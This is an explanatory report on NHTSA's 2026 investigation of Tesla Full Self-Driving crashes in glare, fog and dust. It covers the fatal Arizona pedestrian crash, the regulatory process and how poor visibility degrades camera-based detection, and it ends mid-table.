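# The Nine Reduced-Visibility Crashes in NHTSA's 2026 Investigation of Tesla Full Self-Driving

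## The investigation and the system it examines

On 18 March 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, moved its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software to a deeper stage. It cited nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes investigators had reviewed, the software had not recognised that something was impairing its cameras, or had given no warning until immediately before the crash.

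### What the software does and what it leaves to the driver

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is an optional feature that steers, brakes and accelerates a Tesla on city streets and highways while a human driver watches the road and stands ready to take over. Tesla sold it first as "Beta" and later as "(Supervised)". NHTSA treats the two as a single system. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, defines the system to include every version of the hardware and software that Tesla has deployed on public roads in the United States.

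Tesla labels FSD a partial driving automation system, as NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) noted when the investigation began. The label comes from J3016, a classification by the engineering body SAE International that runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could). Partial automation is Level 2. The car controls steering and speed, but the driver remains responsible for watching the road, recognizing hazards such as a stopped car or a pedestrian, and responding to them. FSD also does much of this monitoring, which complicates the driver's job, because a driver who has seen the car handle one bend after another has little basis for judging when it has stopped detecting the road.

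Tesla's website describes FSD under the headline "Drives for You," which NHTSA singled out. In a footnote in smaller print on the same page, Tesla adds that the driver must actively supervise and that FSD does not make the car autonomous.

FSD senses the road with cameras alone. Tesla previously used radar as well, but in mid-2021 it began moving to the camera-only approach it markets as Tesla Vision. As part of that change, it developed what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. The investigation now centres on this system, which is meant to detect when the cameras' view has become too poor and warn the driver.

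### How a defect investigation proceeds

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) runs the case. The first formal stage is a preliminary evaluation, in which investigators question the manufacturer, look for similar incidents and decide whether to investigate the suspected defect further. A case can end at this stage. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed that preliminary evaluation on 2 July 2026, four years after opening it, because the demonstrated hazard to drivers was low.

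If the suspicion remains, ODI upgrades the case to an engineering analysis. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* notes that the agency must go through this stage before it can pursue a recall. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes it as the last investigative step. ODI then either closes the file or seeks a recall. An upgrade is therefore a decision to investigate further, and NHTSA accordingly said in March 2026 that the available data "raise concerns".

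The manufacturer can also act before NHTSA does. In the July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla to list every change to FSD that bears on the alleged defect and to say for each whether it intends to file a safety recall. If it does not, it must give its technical or legal grounds. The question matters because Tesla can update its cars over the air, and an update may repair a defect that no one has declared.

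The investigation started with SGO reports rather than with owner complaints, as most familiar defect cases do. Manufacturers must file these crash reports under NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021 when an automated driving or driver assistance system was in use during or shortly before a crash. Seven of the nine crashes have SGO numbers, and NHTSA names the manufacturer as the source of the other two reports. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026), which would list any consumer complaints, has no entries. All nine crashes therefore came to the investigation through Tesla's submissions, which makes the audit that NHTSA (2025) opened into the company's late SGO reports somewhat more important. Tesla attributed the delays to a data-collection fault that it said it had fixed.

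### From four crashes to nine

ODI opened the preliminary evaluation, numbered PE24031, on 17 October 2024. It had four SGO reports and estimated that 2,410,002 Model S, X, 3, Y and Cybertruck vehicles, up to model year 2024, had FSD. NHTSA wanted to know how FSD performed in poor visibility, whether similar crashes had occurred, and what Tesla had since changed in the software.

Much of what followed was not public. ODI sent its first questions on 5 November 2024, and Tesla sent its initial answer on 18 December with its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024). About a month after follow-up questions were sent on 1 July 2025, Tesla handed over its answer in meetings. That answer has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

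In December 2025 the agency asked for data on 22 SGO incidents, and Tesla replied two weeks later, again asking for confidentiality, in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025). NHTSA eventually counted nine crashes, so at least 13 of the 22 incidents were not among them. On 3 March 2026 the agency requested information about eight incidents. The cover letter for Tesla's answer, also titled *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), is dated 9 March, nine days before the upgrade.

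On 18 March, seventeen months after the investigation began, ODI issued two short memos under the same title. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closed PE24031, and the other memo opened the engineering analysis, EA26002, covering the nine crashes and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. ODI also named six more recent incidents, not among the nine, that might be related and said it would analyse them in the new stage.

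The vehicle count rose by 793,752, or about a third. The closing memo, written on the same day, still has the old figure of 2,410,002. The new file has a different list of products, which runs to model year 2026, so the increase seems to reflect newer cars coming into scope. The count is an estimate of cars that have FSD, whether or not their owners use it. In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla which cars had an active subscription and how many miles the fleet had covered each month under FSD and under manual driving. Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes would require data of that kind.

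NHTSA is also conducting a separate investigation of FSD, which concerns traffic violations such as mishandled signals and lane markings. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) belongs to that investigation.

### The July 2026 letter and the position since

The letter of 2 July 2026 has 24 numbered requests, many with long lists of sub-questions. NHTSA asked for the speed, software version, video and alert history of each relevant crash, for the data Tesla used to train and test the degradation detection system, and for the reasons for changes to the alerts. It asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". It also listed fifteen public statements about FSD by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asked whether each was accurate. Answers were due on 12 August. A company that does not reply fully and on time can face penalties of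 up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Tesla asked for more time on 5 August and got it the next day for eight of the 24 requests, as NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) records. The new date was 23 September. Tesla's stated reason was in each case that finding and compiling the material would take longer than the original deadline allowed. The eight include several of the most informative:

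- the crash-by-crash data;
- the "Radar Saves Us" material;
- Tesla's tests and studies of the alleged defect;
- the list of software changes, with the question about a recall;
- the documentation of direct photon counting, a camera-processing change that Tesla says removes the effect of glare.

Responses to the other sixteen requests were still due on 12 August, including those on how the software detects poor visibility and why Tesla changed its alerts.

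The extension is the last step on the public record. As of early December 2026, no answer from Tesla, further extension, recall or closure had been made public, and EA26002 appeared to be still open. Tesla may still have met the two deadlines, since the way it handled its earlier answers suggests it could have replied in full without the substance becoming public.

### How the alleged defect changed

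NHTSA rewrote its description of what might be wrong with the cars between the two stages. In October 2024 it described the problem as a failure of "system engineering controls to react appropriately" to reduced visibility on the road. That description is broad, because engineering controls could be anything the designers built in to keep the car safe in poor visibility, and an appropriate reaction might be to slow down, brake for a half-seen shape, or hand control back to the driver.

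By March 2026, the alleged defect was now the failure of one component, the degradation detection system, "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". ODI used this wording in both March memos, including the one in the closed file, and the July letter repeats it as the formal definition.

The new version tests whether the software detects when the cameras cannot see and whether it alerts the driver. It does not require the cameras to see through fog. If a car loses the road in a cloud of dust but detects this at once and alerts the driver in good time, it has not shown the alleged defect, even if a crash follows. It has shown that defect if it gives no alert, even if the driver happens to brake.

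This fits the way Level 2 divides responsibility between the driver and the system. Tesla can answer the complaint that FSD did not brake for a vehicle hidden in glare by saying that braking was ultimately the driver's responsibility. That answer is weaker against the complaint that the driver had no warning. NHTSA made much the same point in July, when it wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that their cars were in conditions FSD could not handle, or that it was up to them to intervene.

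The narrowing also affects the possible remedy. A better detector and an earlier alert would address the concern as now worded, and Tesla could probably deliver both through software. The 2024 wording left more room to argue that cameras alone are not enough, which would point to new hardware at a far higher cost.

NHTSA's questions go beyond the narrower charge. It still wants to know how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, what sensors each version since 2020 has used, and whether the car brakes or steers as it hands over control. It needs some of this information anyway, because it can only judge whether an alert was late if it knows when the cameras began to fail. Perception also remains part of the case. In the March memos, NHTSA wrote that in each of the further crashes ODI found in Tesla's answers, FSD had lost track of a lead vehicle (the vehicle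 ahead in its own path) or had never detected it.

ODI has said that an appropriate warning under the new definition leaves the driver "sufficient time to respond", but it has not published a number of seconds.

### What counts as reduced visibility

The July letter defines reduced visibility conditions as circumstances, such as airborne obscurants or light sources, that the vehicle cannot clear and that stop the software from properly classifying objects or the path ahead.

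The first half of the definition leaves out ordinary rain and darkness. NHTSA notes in a footnote that a car may clear "general rain" with its wipers and darkness with its headlights. Under this wording, rain too heavy for the wipers would presumably still qualify. The second half depends on how the software performs, not on what a person would see, so the definition covers a thin haze that FSD can't handle but not fog that impairs only a human driver.

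The definition's treatment of glare is unclear. It includes light sources, but according to the same footnote, exposure compensation may deal with light shining into the camera. These statements are consistent if glare counts only when the camera can no longer adjust for it. On that reading, Tesla's claim about direct photon counting matters because if the camera could handle all glare, glare would be outside the investigation's scope for any car with the update.

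A definition based on how well the software performed could let Tesla, which holds the data, decide which crashes qualify. The letter limits that discretion by requiring Tesla to report every US crash that meets two conditions. FSD must have been active at some point between 15 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash, and there must be a sign of reduced visibility from the car's own detection, a later assessment or a consumer's allegation. These include crashes in which the Tesla touched nothing but allegedly contributed to another vehicle's collision.

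## What is public about each of the nine crashes

NHTSA has not published individual accounts of the nine crashes. Its March 2026 memos give totals, seven report numbers and a general description of what went wrong. Details of any one crash have to come from its row in the SGO data, the police or a driver willing to talk. Only the fatal crash has a reasonably full public account. The car's model and year are public for three others, and even the model is not established for the remaining five.

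The vehicle details come from CarComplaints.com's *Tesla Full Self-Driving (FSD) Crashes Investigated After Fatality*, which matched the first four report numbers to cars. *Fog, dust, and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (Krisher, 2024) gives the month and place of the fatal crash, taken from NHTSA's database. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, carried an Arizona police statement on what the car hit.

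| Report number | Listed by NHTSA since | Vehicle | Month and place | What the Tesla struck | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13781-8004 | October 2024 | 2021 Model Y | November 2023, Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona | A stopped Toyota 4Runner and a person who had got out of it | One death |
| 13781-7181 | October 2024 | 2022 Model 3 | Not established | Not established | One person hurt in this crash or one of the next two |
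| 13781-7381 | October 2024 | 2019 Model 3 | Not established | Not established | As above |
| 13781-7767 | October 2024 | 2022 Model 3 | Not established | Not established | As above |
| 13781-7964 | March 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Probably none |
| 13781-8977 | March 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Probably none |
| 13781-9267 | March 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Probably none |
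| No public number | March 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established | None counted |
| No public number | March 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established | None counted |

"Not established" means that neither NHTSA's case documents nor these press accounts give the detail for that crash. Tesla has not necessarily redacted it, and the SGO data may show it for the seven numbered crashes.

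The table has no columns for speed or visibility because NHTSA's case documents give no speed for any of the nine crashes and do not match visibility conditions to individual crashes. They list glare, fog and airborne dust only for the group, with no count for each.

### What a public crash report contains

Anyone can download the SGO reports as a spreadsheet with one row per report. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, the guide to the data fields, warns that the entries may be incomplete or unverified.

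A Tesla report that is not among the nine gives an idea of what a row holds. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces report 13781-10653, about a crash in Las Vegas in April 2025. The public can see that a 2026 Model Y was travelling straight ahead on a highway at 69 mph in clear weather when it collided with a passenger car. Injury severity is listed as "unknown". A notice that the text may contain confidential business information replaces the narrative, which is the free-text account of what happened.

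For a fatal Model X crash that Electrek examined, Tesla redacted the narrative, the software version, the name of the driver assistance system in use, and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. Yet it reported having the car's event data recorder (which stores speed and braking around an impact), its telematics, video and the police report.

If Tesla treated the seven numbered reports the same way, their rows probably show a month, a town, a speed and the type of object struck. They would not show which version of the degradation detection system the car was running or whether the car gave an alert, which is the central question in the investigation.

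Because the system's name is redacted, someone reading the spreadsheet also cannot tell crashes under FSD from crashes under Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver assistance system, and so cannot find other FSD crashes in poor visibility without help from NHTSA. The weather column is of limited use here, since a crash caused by low sun would presumably be listed as "clear".

Drivers can release more information than Tesla does. After an Ohio man named Doty crashed at a railway crossing on 8 May 2024 while using FSD, he requested Tesla's crash report and gave it to reporters along with the car's video. According to NBC San Diego, the car was travelling at about 60 mph towards a moving train when it veered right, hit the crossing arm and skidded off the road. Doty said the car had not recognised the train. The public has far less information about most of the nine crashes, but no public document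 links Doty's crash to any of their report numbers, so these details cannot be used to fill in a row of the table.

### What the report numbers and models suggest

NHTSA appears to number reports in the order it receives them. The Las Vegas crash of April 2025 has a higher number than any of the seven, and the incidents that the agency called "recent" in March 2026 have higher numbers still. In the March memos, NHTSA dates the report on the fatal crash, number 8004, to 27 June 2024. If the numbers do follow the order of receipt, the agency already had reports 7181, 7381, 7767 and 7964 by that date and received 8977 and 9267 later.

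Report 7964's number falls between those of two of the four reports with which ODI opened the investigation in October 2024, but ODI did not include it at first. Perhaps nothing in the report as filed indicated poor visibility, and ODI recognised the crash as relevant only after Tesla had answered its questions. ODI may also have had another reason for leaving it out. The report had apparently been in NHTSA's database for months before the agency counted the crash.

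The report numbers are a poor guide to when the crashes happened. Tesla reported the fatal crash seven months after it occurred. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter sent to Tesla during the audit of its late reports, lists Report 7181 as potentially delayed, so that crash probably happened well before Tesla reported it.

The four cars with a known model are all Model 3s or Model Ys. These are Tesla's best-selling cars, and four is too few to suggest that they are more prone to the problem than a Model S or X. One of the four is a 2019 Model 3, which Tesla built before it began moving away from radar in mid-2021, so at least one of the nine cars was not designed from the start to drive by cameras alone. It is not public whether that car's software still used radar at the time of the crash.

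### The two crashes without public numbers

The two crashes that NHTSA attributes to the manufacturer have no published report number, so the public cannot look them up.

In its July letter, NHTSA said it was listing the SGO numbers of the nine crashes "when available", but it listed only the same seven. Owner complaints don't help identify the crashes either, because NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026), the complaint list for the closed evaluation, is empty, as is the list for the engineering analysis.

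The failure table in the March memos sorts the crashes by source, and its "Manufacturer" column lists zero injuries and zero deaths. So as far as NHTSA knows, nobody was hurt in either of these two crashes.

ODI most likely learned of them from Tesla's answers during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA has not said why they have no SGO number. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that manufacturers must report "certain crashes", and a minor collision with no injuries may not have qualified. Or Tesla may have failed to report crashes that did qualify, which would be a compliance problem separate from the alleged defect. NHTSA seems to expect more crashes without SGO numbers, because in July it asked Tesla to give the SGO number of each relevant crash "if any".

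### One injury or two

The injury figures in the March memos look inconsistent, but they are easier to follow alongside those from October 2024, when the investigation covered four crashes.

| | October 2024 (four crashes) | March 2026 (nine crashes) |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with an injury | 1 | 2 |
| People injured | 1 | 1 |
| Crashes with a death | 1 | 1 |
| People killed | 1 | 1 |

NHTSA counted two crashes with an injury but only one injured person, although two such crashes should mean at least two injured people. A news report that mentions either two injury crashes or a single injury can therefore be quoting the table correctly.

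In 2026, NHTSA probably included the fatal crash among the crashes with an injury but counted the person who died only as a death. In 2024, it had counted the fatal crash separately. It wrote then that one Tesla had fatally struck a pedestrian and that "one additional crash" involved a reported injury, which matches the 2024 column. If NHTSA did change its method, the second injury crash in 2026 is the fatal one, and the totals are one person killed and one person injured.

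This is an inference, since NHTSA has not explained the figures. One of the newly added crashes could instead have injured an unknown number of people, and an official might have entered it in the first line of the table but not the second. There could also be a clerical error. But the first reading accounts for every figure without assuming an unreported casualty.

It also means that the five crashes added after October 2024 involved no known injuries. The counted harm would then be limited to the first four crashes, with a death in Arizona and an injury in one of the three Model 3 crashes. It is not established how badly that person was hurt or whether they were in the Tesla.

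### Six later incidents that are not among the nine

When it opened the engineering analysis, NHTSA named six more SGO reports that it intended to analyse:

- 13781-11937
- 13781-13211
- 13781-13569
- 13781-13633
- 13781-13693
- 13781-13788

It gave no vehicle, date, place, visibility condition or injury for any of them. The rows in the SGO data do not establish those details either. The six are not in the failure table, and NHTSA was still referring to nine crashes in July 2026.

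Adding the six other incidents to the nine would be a mistake, because some may turn out to have involved good visibility or a car that gave a timely warning. Most of the 22 incidents that ODI asked Tesla about in December 2025 never entered the count.

These six crashes could still matter to the outcome. If NHTSA numbers reports in order of receipt, Tesla filed all six after the Las Vegas report, and so no earlier than April 2025, the month it said publicly that direct photon counting had eliminated the effect of glare. Tesla had also begun work on an update to the degradation detection system in June 2024. Some of the six cars may therefore have been running newer software than the cars in the earlier crashes, although in March NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it. A confirmed failure on an updated car would be evidence that the update had not fixed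 the problem.

### What the crashes have in common

NHTSA describes the same basic sequence in each crash. A Tesla with FSD engaged drove into conditions that impaired its cameras, and the driver got no useful warning before the crash.

That description covers both crashes in which the software never registered that its view had deteriorated and crashes in which it registered this too late to help. Fixing the first kind would require better detection, while fixing the second might require only a lower threshold or a faster alert. NHTSA has not said how many of the nine crashes fall into each group.

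Two of NHTSA's other findings are equally hard to match to particular crashes. Tesla's analysis suggested that the updated detection system might have affected three of the nine, but NHTSA did not name the three. NHTSA also did not say whether the Teslas hit the lead vehicles that FSD lost or never detected, though a rear-end collision is the obvious possibility.

NHTSA asked Tesla in July for data that would settle such questions, so the data may exist. For each relevant crash, it requested the speed, software version, video, alert history and exact coordinates, the time between the last visibility alert and the crash, a reconstruction of what the driver's screen would have displayed, and FSD's planned path.

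NHTSA may already have some of this information for the nine crashes, because it discussed individual incidents with Tesla before the upgrade, but the public has none of it. Without the narratives or the video, an outsider cannot tell whether a driver was looking at the road or had begun to brake. An outsider also cannot judge whether an attentive person could have seen the hazard through the same glare or dust, and so whether the driver could have acted on an earlier warning.

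## The fatal crash on Interstate 17 in Arizona

Johna Story died on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, about 100 miles north of Phoenix. Hers was the first known pedestrian death tied to FSD, according to Electrek's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal ‘Full Self-Driving’ pedestrian crash*. The crash is the only one of the nine that an outsider can follow almost from start to finish, because the police described it publicly, the driver wrote a statement, and Bloomberg News published video from the car.

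### The sequence of events

This basic account comes from a statement by the Arizona Department of Public Safety, the state police agency, as summarised in EnergyCapital HTX's *US to probe Texas-based Tesla's self-driving system after pedestrian killed*, a copy of an October 2024 Associated Press report. The police said the crash happened just after 5 p.m. on 27 November 2023. An earlier collision between two vehicles had closed the left lane. A Toyota 4Runner had stopped there, and two of the people in it got out to direct traffic. The Tesla, a red Model Y, hit the 4Runner and one of the two people directing traffic, a 71-year-old woman from Mesa, who died at the scene.

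The sun sets there at about a quarter past five in late November, so it would have been a few degrees above the horizon. A police spokesman said glare had contributed to the first collision as well.

The police statement does not give the Tesla's speed. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg article, says only that the car struck Story "at high speed". The crash's row in the SGO data probably includes the speed.

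### What the video adds

Bloomberg reconstructed the crash in 2025, partly from videos and photographs it obtained through public-records requests. That June, Axios directed readers to the footage and said it showed the moments before the crash.

The motoring site Carscoops gives a fuller description. Direct sunlight on the horizon hides the road ahead, but signs of trouble are visible: a car in the right lane slows down, vehicles are parked on the right shoulder, and a bystander is waving for traffic to slow. The Model Y then veers left and back towards the road before it hits the parked 4Runner and Story.

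The camera image still contained evidence of a hazard even where the road was no longer visible, but it is less clear how much weight that evidence deserves. Someone watching the video knows what is about to happen and can replay it, while the driver had a few seconds at most. The recording is also an imperfect guide to what the driver could see or what data FSD used, because human eyes handle strong contrast differently from a camera and the saved video may not match the software's input.

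The driver's written statement to the police fits the video. He wrote that cars had stopped in front of him and that "by the time I saw them, I had no place to go". He had an interest in saying so, but the police concluded that the sun had been in his eyes.

Neither Carscoops' description nor the police statement mentions braking or specifies whether the driver or FSD made the swerve. If the driver did, he had seen the stopped vehicles before the software responded effectively, if it responded at all. If FSD made the swerve, it had detected something, but too late. A forward-facing video can't show which happened. Determining that would require the car's record of steering and pedal inputs, along with FSD's planned path.

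The 4Runner's position also matters. The police say it stopped, but not whether it was in a traffic lane. If it was in the Tesla's lane, FSD had been heading straight for a stationary vehicle. If it was to one side, the swerve may have caused the collision, which makes it more important to know who was steering.

### The evidence that FSD was on

Neither the police report nor the driver's statement mentions FSD, Autopilot or cruise control. Carscoops noticed this and was somewhat cautious about Bloomberg's claim that FSD was engaged.

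The evidence that FSD was engaged comes from Tesla. The company reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began work on a software update the next day. NHTSA later opened the investigation with this crash and three others, writing that in each a Tesla had entered an area of reduced visibility with FSD engaged. Although the police report does not mention FSD, this evidence is fairly strong because Tesla had little reason to tell a regulator that its software was on if it was not.

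The SGO data does not establish who was in control at the moment of impact. Under NHTSA's guide to the data, a system counts as engaged if it was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until the crash ended. At 65 mph, a car travels more than half a mile in 30 seconds. The driver could have taken over near the end of that distance, and the system would still count as engaged. The earlier part of the drive matters more for the alleged defect, though, because that is when the software should have detected the glare and warned him.

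There is no public information on whether FSD warned the Tesla's driver, and NHTSA has not said whether the system missed the glare altogether or gave an alert too late. The agency's finding about lead vehicles concerns only the additional crashes identified from Tesla's answers, so it doesn't show that FSD failed to detect the 4Runner, even if that seems likely.

### Two dates for one crash

The police date the crash to 27 November 2023, while NHTSA's closing memo dates it to 28 November. Electrek's settlement story also gives 28 November, though it may have taken the date from NHTSA.

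Time zones would explain why the two dates differ. Rimrock is seven hours behind Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the international reference for clocks, so a crash there just after 5 p.m. on November 27 happened just after midnight on November 28 in UTC.

Electrek, which has been matching Tesla's redacted SGO reports to crashes covered in the local press, says that Tesla logs incident times in UTC. NHTSA's guide defines that field as local time, and an official copying the date from the report could easily have missed the difference.

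This is an inference, as neither NHTSA nor Tesla has explained the dates. The SGO data could help test it, because although it gives only the month of each crash, it has a separate field for the time. A time a few minutes after midnight would support the explanation, while one a few minutes after 5 p.m. would count against it. For now, 27 November is the better date, because it comes from the agency that attended the scene and uses the local calendar.

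If Tesla does log its crashes in UTC, researchers could miss other glare crashes too. A researcher might reasonably look for such crashes by searching the SGO data for times near sunrise or sunset, but a sunset crash in Arizona would appear to have happened in the middle of the night.

### How the authorities assigned blame

The police did not charge the Tesla driver. Raul Garcia, the department's spokesman, told the Associated Press that this was because the sun in the driver's eyes had caused the collision.

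A state crash record lists the driver's speed as too fast for conditions, according to *NHTSA’s investigation into Tesla “full self-driving” has link to Arizona*, a post on an Arizona bicycle-law blog. The post identifies the crash as incident 4118066 in the state transportation department's files. It does not reproduce the record, so the claim depends on the blogger's reading of it.

The two findings can both be true. An entry of this kind describes what contributed to a crash, and the police may record it without believing that they could or should prove an offence. But the findings reflect different views of when glare excuses a driver. Garcia's explanation treats the glare as outside the driver's control. The blogger calls that "more an excuse than anything else" and argues that drivers who cannot see must slow down enough to avoid whatever may be ahead. On this view, a driver who hits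 something ahead breaks Arizona's basic speed law, even if glare hid it.

Neither finding is much evidence about FSD. The police report does not mention the software, so the officers apparently assessed the crash as ordinary human driving. Garcia's published remarks to the press in October 2024 also concern only the driver, although Tesla had already reported the crash to NHTSA. The decision not to charge the driver is therefore no evidence that the software performed acceptably. The entry about speed also does not establish whether the driver or the software was at fault for it, since FSD can control the accelerator and the driver can override it at any time.

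### Whether a warning would have helped a blinded driver

Tesla's best defence in this case is that the glare blinded the driver too. Carscoops, without endorsing Tesla's approach, says it is unclear how the driver would have seen what was coming even if FSD had handed over control in time. The earlier collision supports this, because glare contributed to it at the same place that evening and nothing in the public accounts suggests that either vehicle involved was using FSD.

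The glare had not, however, made a collision inevitable for everyone on that stretch of road. The 4Runner stopped, the car in the right lane slowed, and several vehicles had reached the shoulder. Their drivers may have had a better view from their lanes, or brake lights ahead to follow, so their success does not prove that the Tesla driver could have done the same.

Another problem with the defence is its assumption that the driver or the software had to see the 4Runner to avoid it. To slow down, either needed only to recognise that the road ahead was no longer visible, which is much easier. The blogger says that both a person and an automated system must slow down when they cannot see.

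A warning could have helped even though the driver presumably knew that the sun was in his eyes, because he could not know whether the cameras were impaired too. Drivers of ordinary cars often ease off the accelerator without much thought when the sun blinds them. With FSD on, the car may hold its speed, and a driver who believes that the cameras still work has a reason to let it. With an alert, he would have known that they did not. There is no public evidence of what this driver believed, but the possibility explains why NHTSA's complaint about warnings does not depend on the driver seeing better than the cameras.

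Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a non-profit group, described the same change of emphasis to the Associated Press when the investigation opened. He said NHTSA's earlier Autopilot inquiry had placed responsibility on the driver, while the agency was now examining whether the system could detect hazards properly, regardless of the driver's attention.

The reply to Tesla's defence also has limits. A car that brakes sharply on an interstate in heavy glare may be hit from behind by a driver who cannot see it, so FSD would have to notice the problem early enough to slow gradually. Whether it could have done so depends on how long the glare had been building before the crash and how fast the car was going, because stopping distance rises steeply with speed. If glare hid the road only a second or two before the car reached the 4Runner, perhaps because the car had just come round a bend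 or over a rise, even a perfect alert might have made little difference.

Under Level 2 automation, the driver was still responsible for watching the road. He could see the sun and was able to brake. Failures by both the software and the driver may have contributed to Story's death.

### The lawsuit and the settlement

Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver. Press reports don't give the court or case number, so it is unclear exactly what she alleged against each.

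The parties settled before a trial could apportion blame. DaSilva (2026), in *Tesla Quietly Settles Suit Over Pedestrian Killed By FSD*, reported the settlement on 26 June 2026, and Claims Journal carried Bloomberg's story on 1 July. Dustin Birch, the daughter's lawyer, said his client was happy to put the case behind her. The parties did not disclose the terms, and a lawyer for Tesla did not respond to Bloomberg.

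Electrek noted that Musk had once promised Tesla would never settle an unjust case, even one it would probably lose. Despite this promise, the settlement is weak evidence that Tesla considered the lawsuit just, because companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial and the risk of a large award. By Electrek's count, Tesla has settled six known lawsuits over FSD or Autopilot crashes since it lost a case in Florida.

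The Florida case suggests what a trial over Story's death might have brought out. A Miami jury found Tesla 33% liable for a fatal crash under Autopilot, which led to a $243 million judgment. According to Electrek, an independent researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. The system and the facts were different, so the percentage does not indicate how an Arizona jury would have decided. But the verdict shows that a jury can hold a driver mostly responsible and still find against the company.

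Because of the settlement, no court will rule on whether FSD should have slowed the Model Y or warned its driver, or on how much the driver was at fault. Lawyers also will not question Tesla's engineers in open court about what the software detected in the last half-minute before the crash, or ask the driver there what he thought the car could detect.

The settlement does not bind NHTSA, which sent its July 2026 letter less than a week after the settlement was first reported. The crash data the agency requested in that letter could resolve several of these questions. But Tesla may ask to keep its answers confidential, whereas a trial would probably have made at least some of that material public.

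## How glare, fog and dust defeat the cameras

FSD can brake for a vehicle only if it has found that vehicle in its camera images. Glare, fog and dust all make this harder by reducing the contrast between the vehicle and its surroundings. They do so in different ways, so a change that helps a lot with glare may do almost nothing for fog.

### From light to a detected vehicle

Light from the road passes through the windscreen and a lens and falls on a sensor, a chip divided into a million or more pixels. During each exposure, a small fraction of a second, every pixel builds up an electric charge in proportion to the light that reaches it, and the sensor turns these charges into numbers. In an ordinary camera, an image signal processor converts the numbers into a picture that looks natural to people. It balances the colours, smooths noise and squeezes a wide range of brightness into the narrower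 range a screen can display.

A neural network, a program trained on many example images, uses the numbers to calculate where vehicles, people and lane markings are likely to be. Cameras do not measure distance directly, so the software estimates it from clues such as a vehicle's apparent size and how its position shifts between images. The software also links successive detections of the same vehicle into a track, which lets it estimate the vehicle's speed and tolerate a brief gap in detection. It then uses all these estimates to plan the Tesla's path.

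Tesla's design will differ in detail from this outline, but any camera-based system needs enough contrast to find an object. If one pixel collects 1,000 photons (particles of light) from a bright stretch of road and the next collects 500 from the dark rear of a car, the contrast is 50%. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that averages 1,000 will vary by about 32, the square root of 1,000, from one exposure to the next. The difference of 500 is roughly sixteen times this noise, so the edge of the car is easy to detect.

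### Glare

A pixel can hold only so much charge. Once it is full, or saturated, it gives the same maximum reading however much more light arrives. If the sun saturates the pixels that cover a stopped car, the sensor records nothing there to distinguish the car from the sky, and later processing cannot recover the missing detail.

The camera can shorten its exposure to keep bright pixels from filling up, but then the dark parts of the scene collect too few photons to rise above the noise. A sensor's dynamic range, the ratio between the brightest and faintest light it can record at once, limits how well this compromise can work. According to Electrek's *Tesla hints at new camera upgrade*, which estimates some of the specifications, the range is about 110 decibels (roughly 300,000 to 1) in cars with Tesla's Hardware 3 computer and more than 120 decibels (roughly 1,000,000 to 1) in those with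 the newer Hardware 4. The sun can be more than a million times brighter than the shaded back of a car, so even the better sensor may lose detail in the brightest or darkest parts of the scene.

The sun is only about half a degree wide, however, so saturation alone would hide only a small patch of the image. Much of the remaining damage to the image comes from scattered light. Dirt on the windscreen, tiny scratches and the surfaces of the lens spread some of the sunlight over the rest of the image as a bright veil. If the veil adds 19,000 photons to each of the two pixels in the example, they collect 20,000 and 19,500, and the contrast between them drops from 50% to 2.5%.

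The original difference of 500 photons is still there, and it is more than three times the noise, which has grown to about 141 photons. A system that works with precise readings could therefore still find the edge of the car. Detail obscured by scattered glare is partly recoverable as long as the pixels have not saturated.

A clean windscreen also helps, because a greasy film that a driver barely notices in shade can cause glare in direct sun. Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors in April 2026 that recent versions make FSD unavailable when residue obscures the camera's view (EVWire, 2026). Musk added that owners have to clean the inside of the glass.

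### Fog and dust

Fog consists of water droplets that scatter light out of its original path. Some of the light from a distant car never reaches the camera, while the droplets in between scatter daylight towards it, so the car fades into a uniform grey. In even fog, contrast falls with distance according to a simple formula:

C(d) = C₀ × exp(−βd)

C₀ is the contrast close up, d is the distance and β measures how strongly the fog scatters light. If 5% of the original contrast is left at 100 metres, β is ln(20)/100, or about 0.03 per metre. At 50 metres, exp(−1.5), or about 22%, is left. Fog twice as dense has a β of about 0.06 per metre.

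| Distance | Contrast left, β = 0.03 | Contrast left, β = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 47% | 22% |
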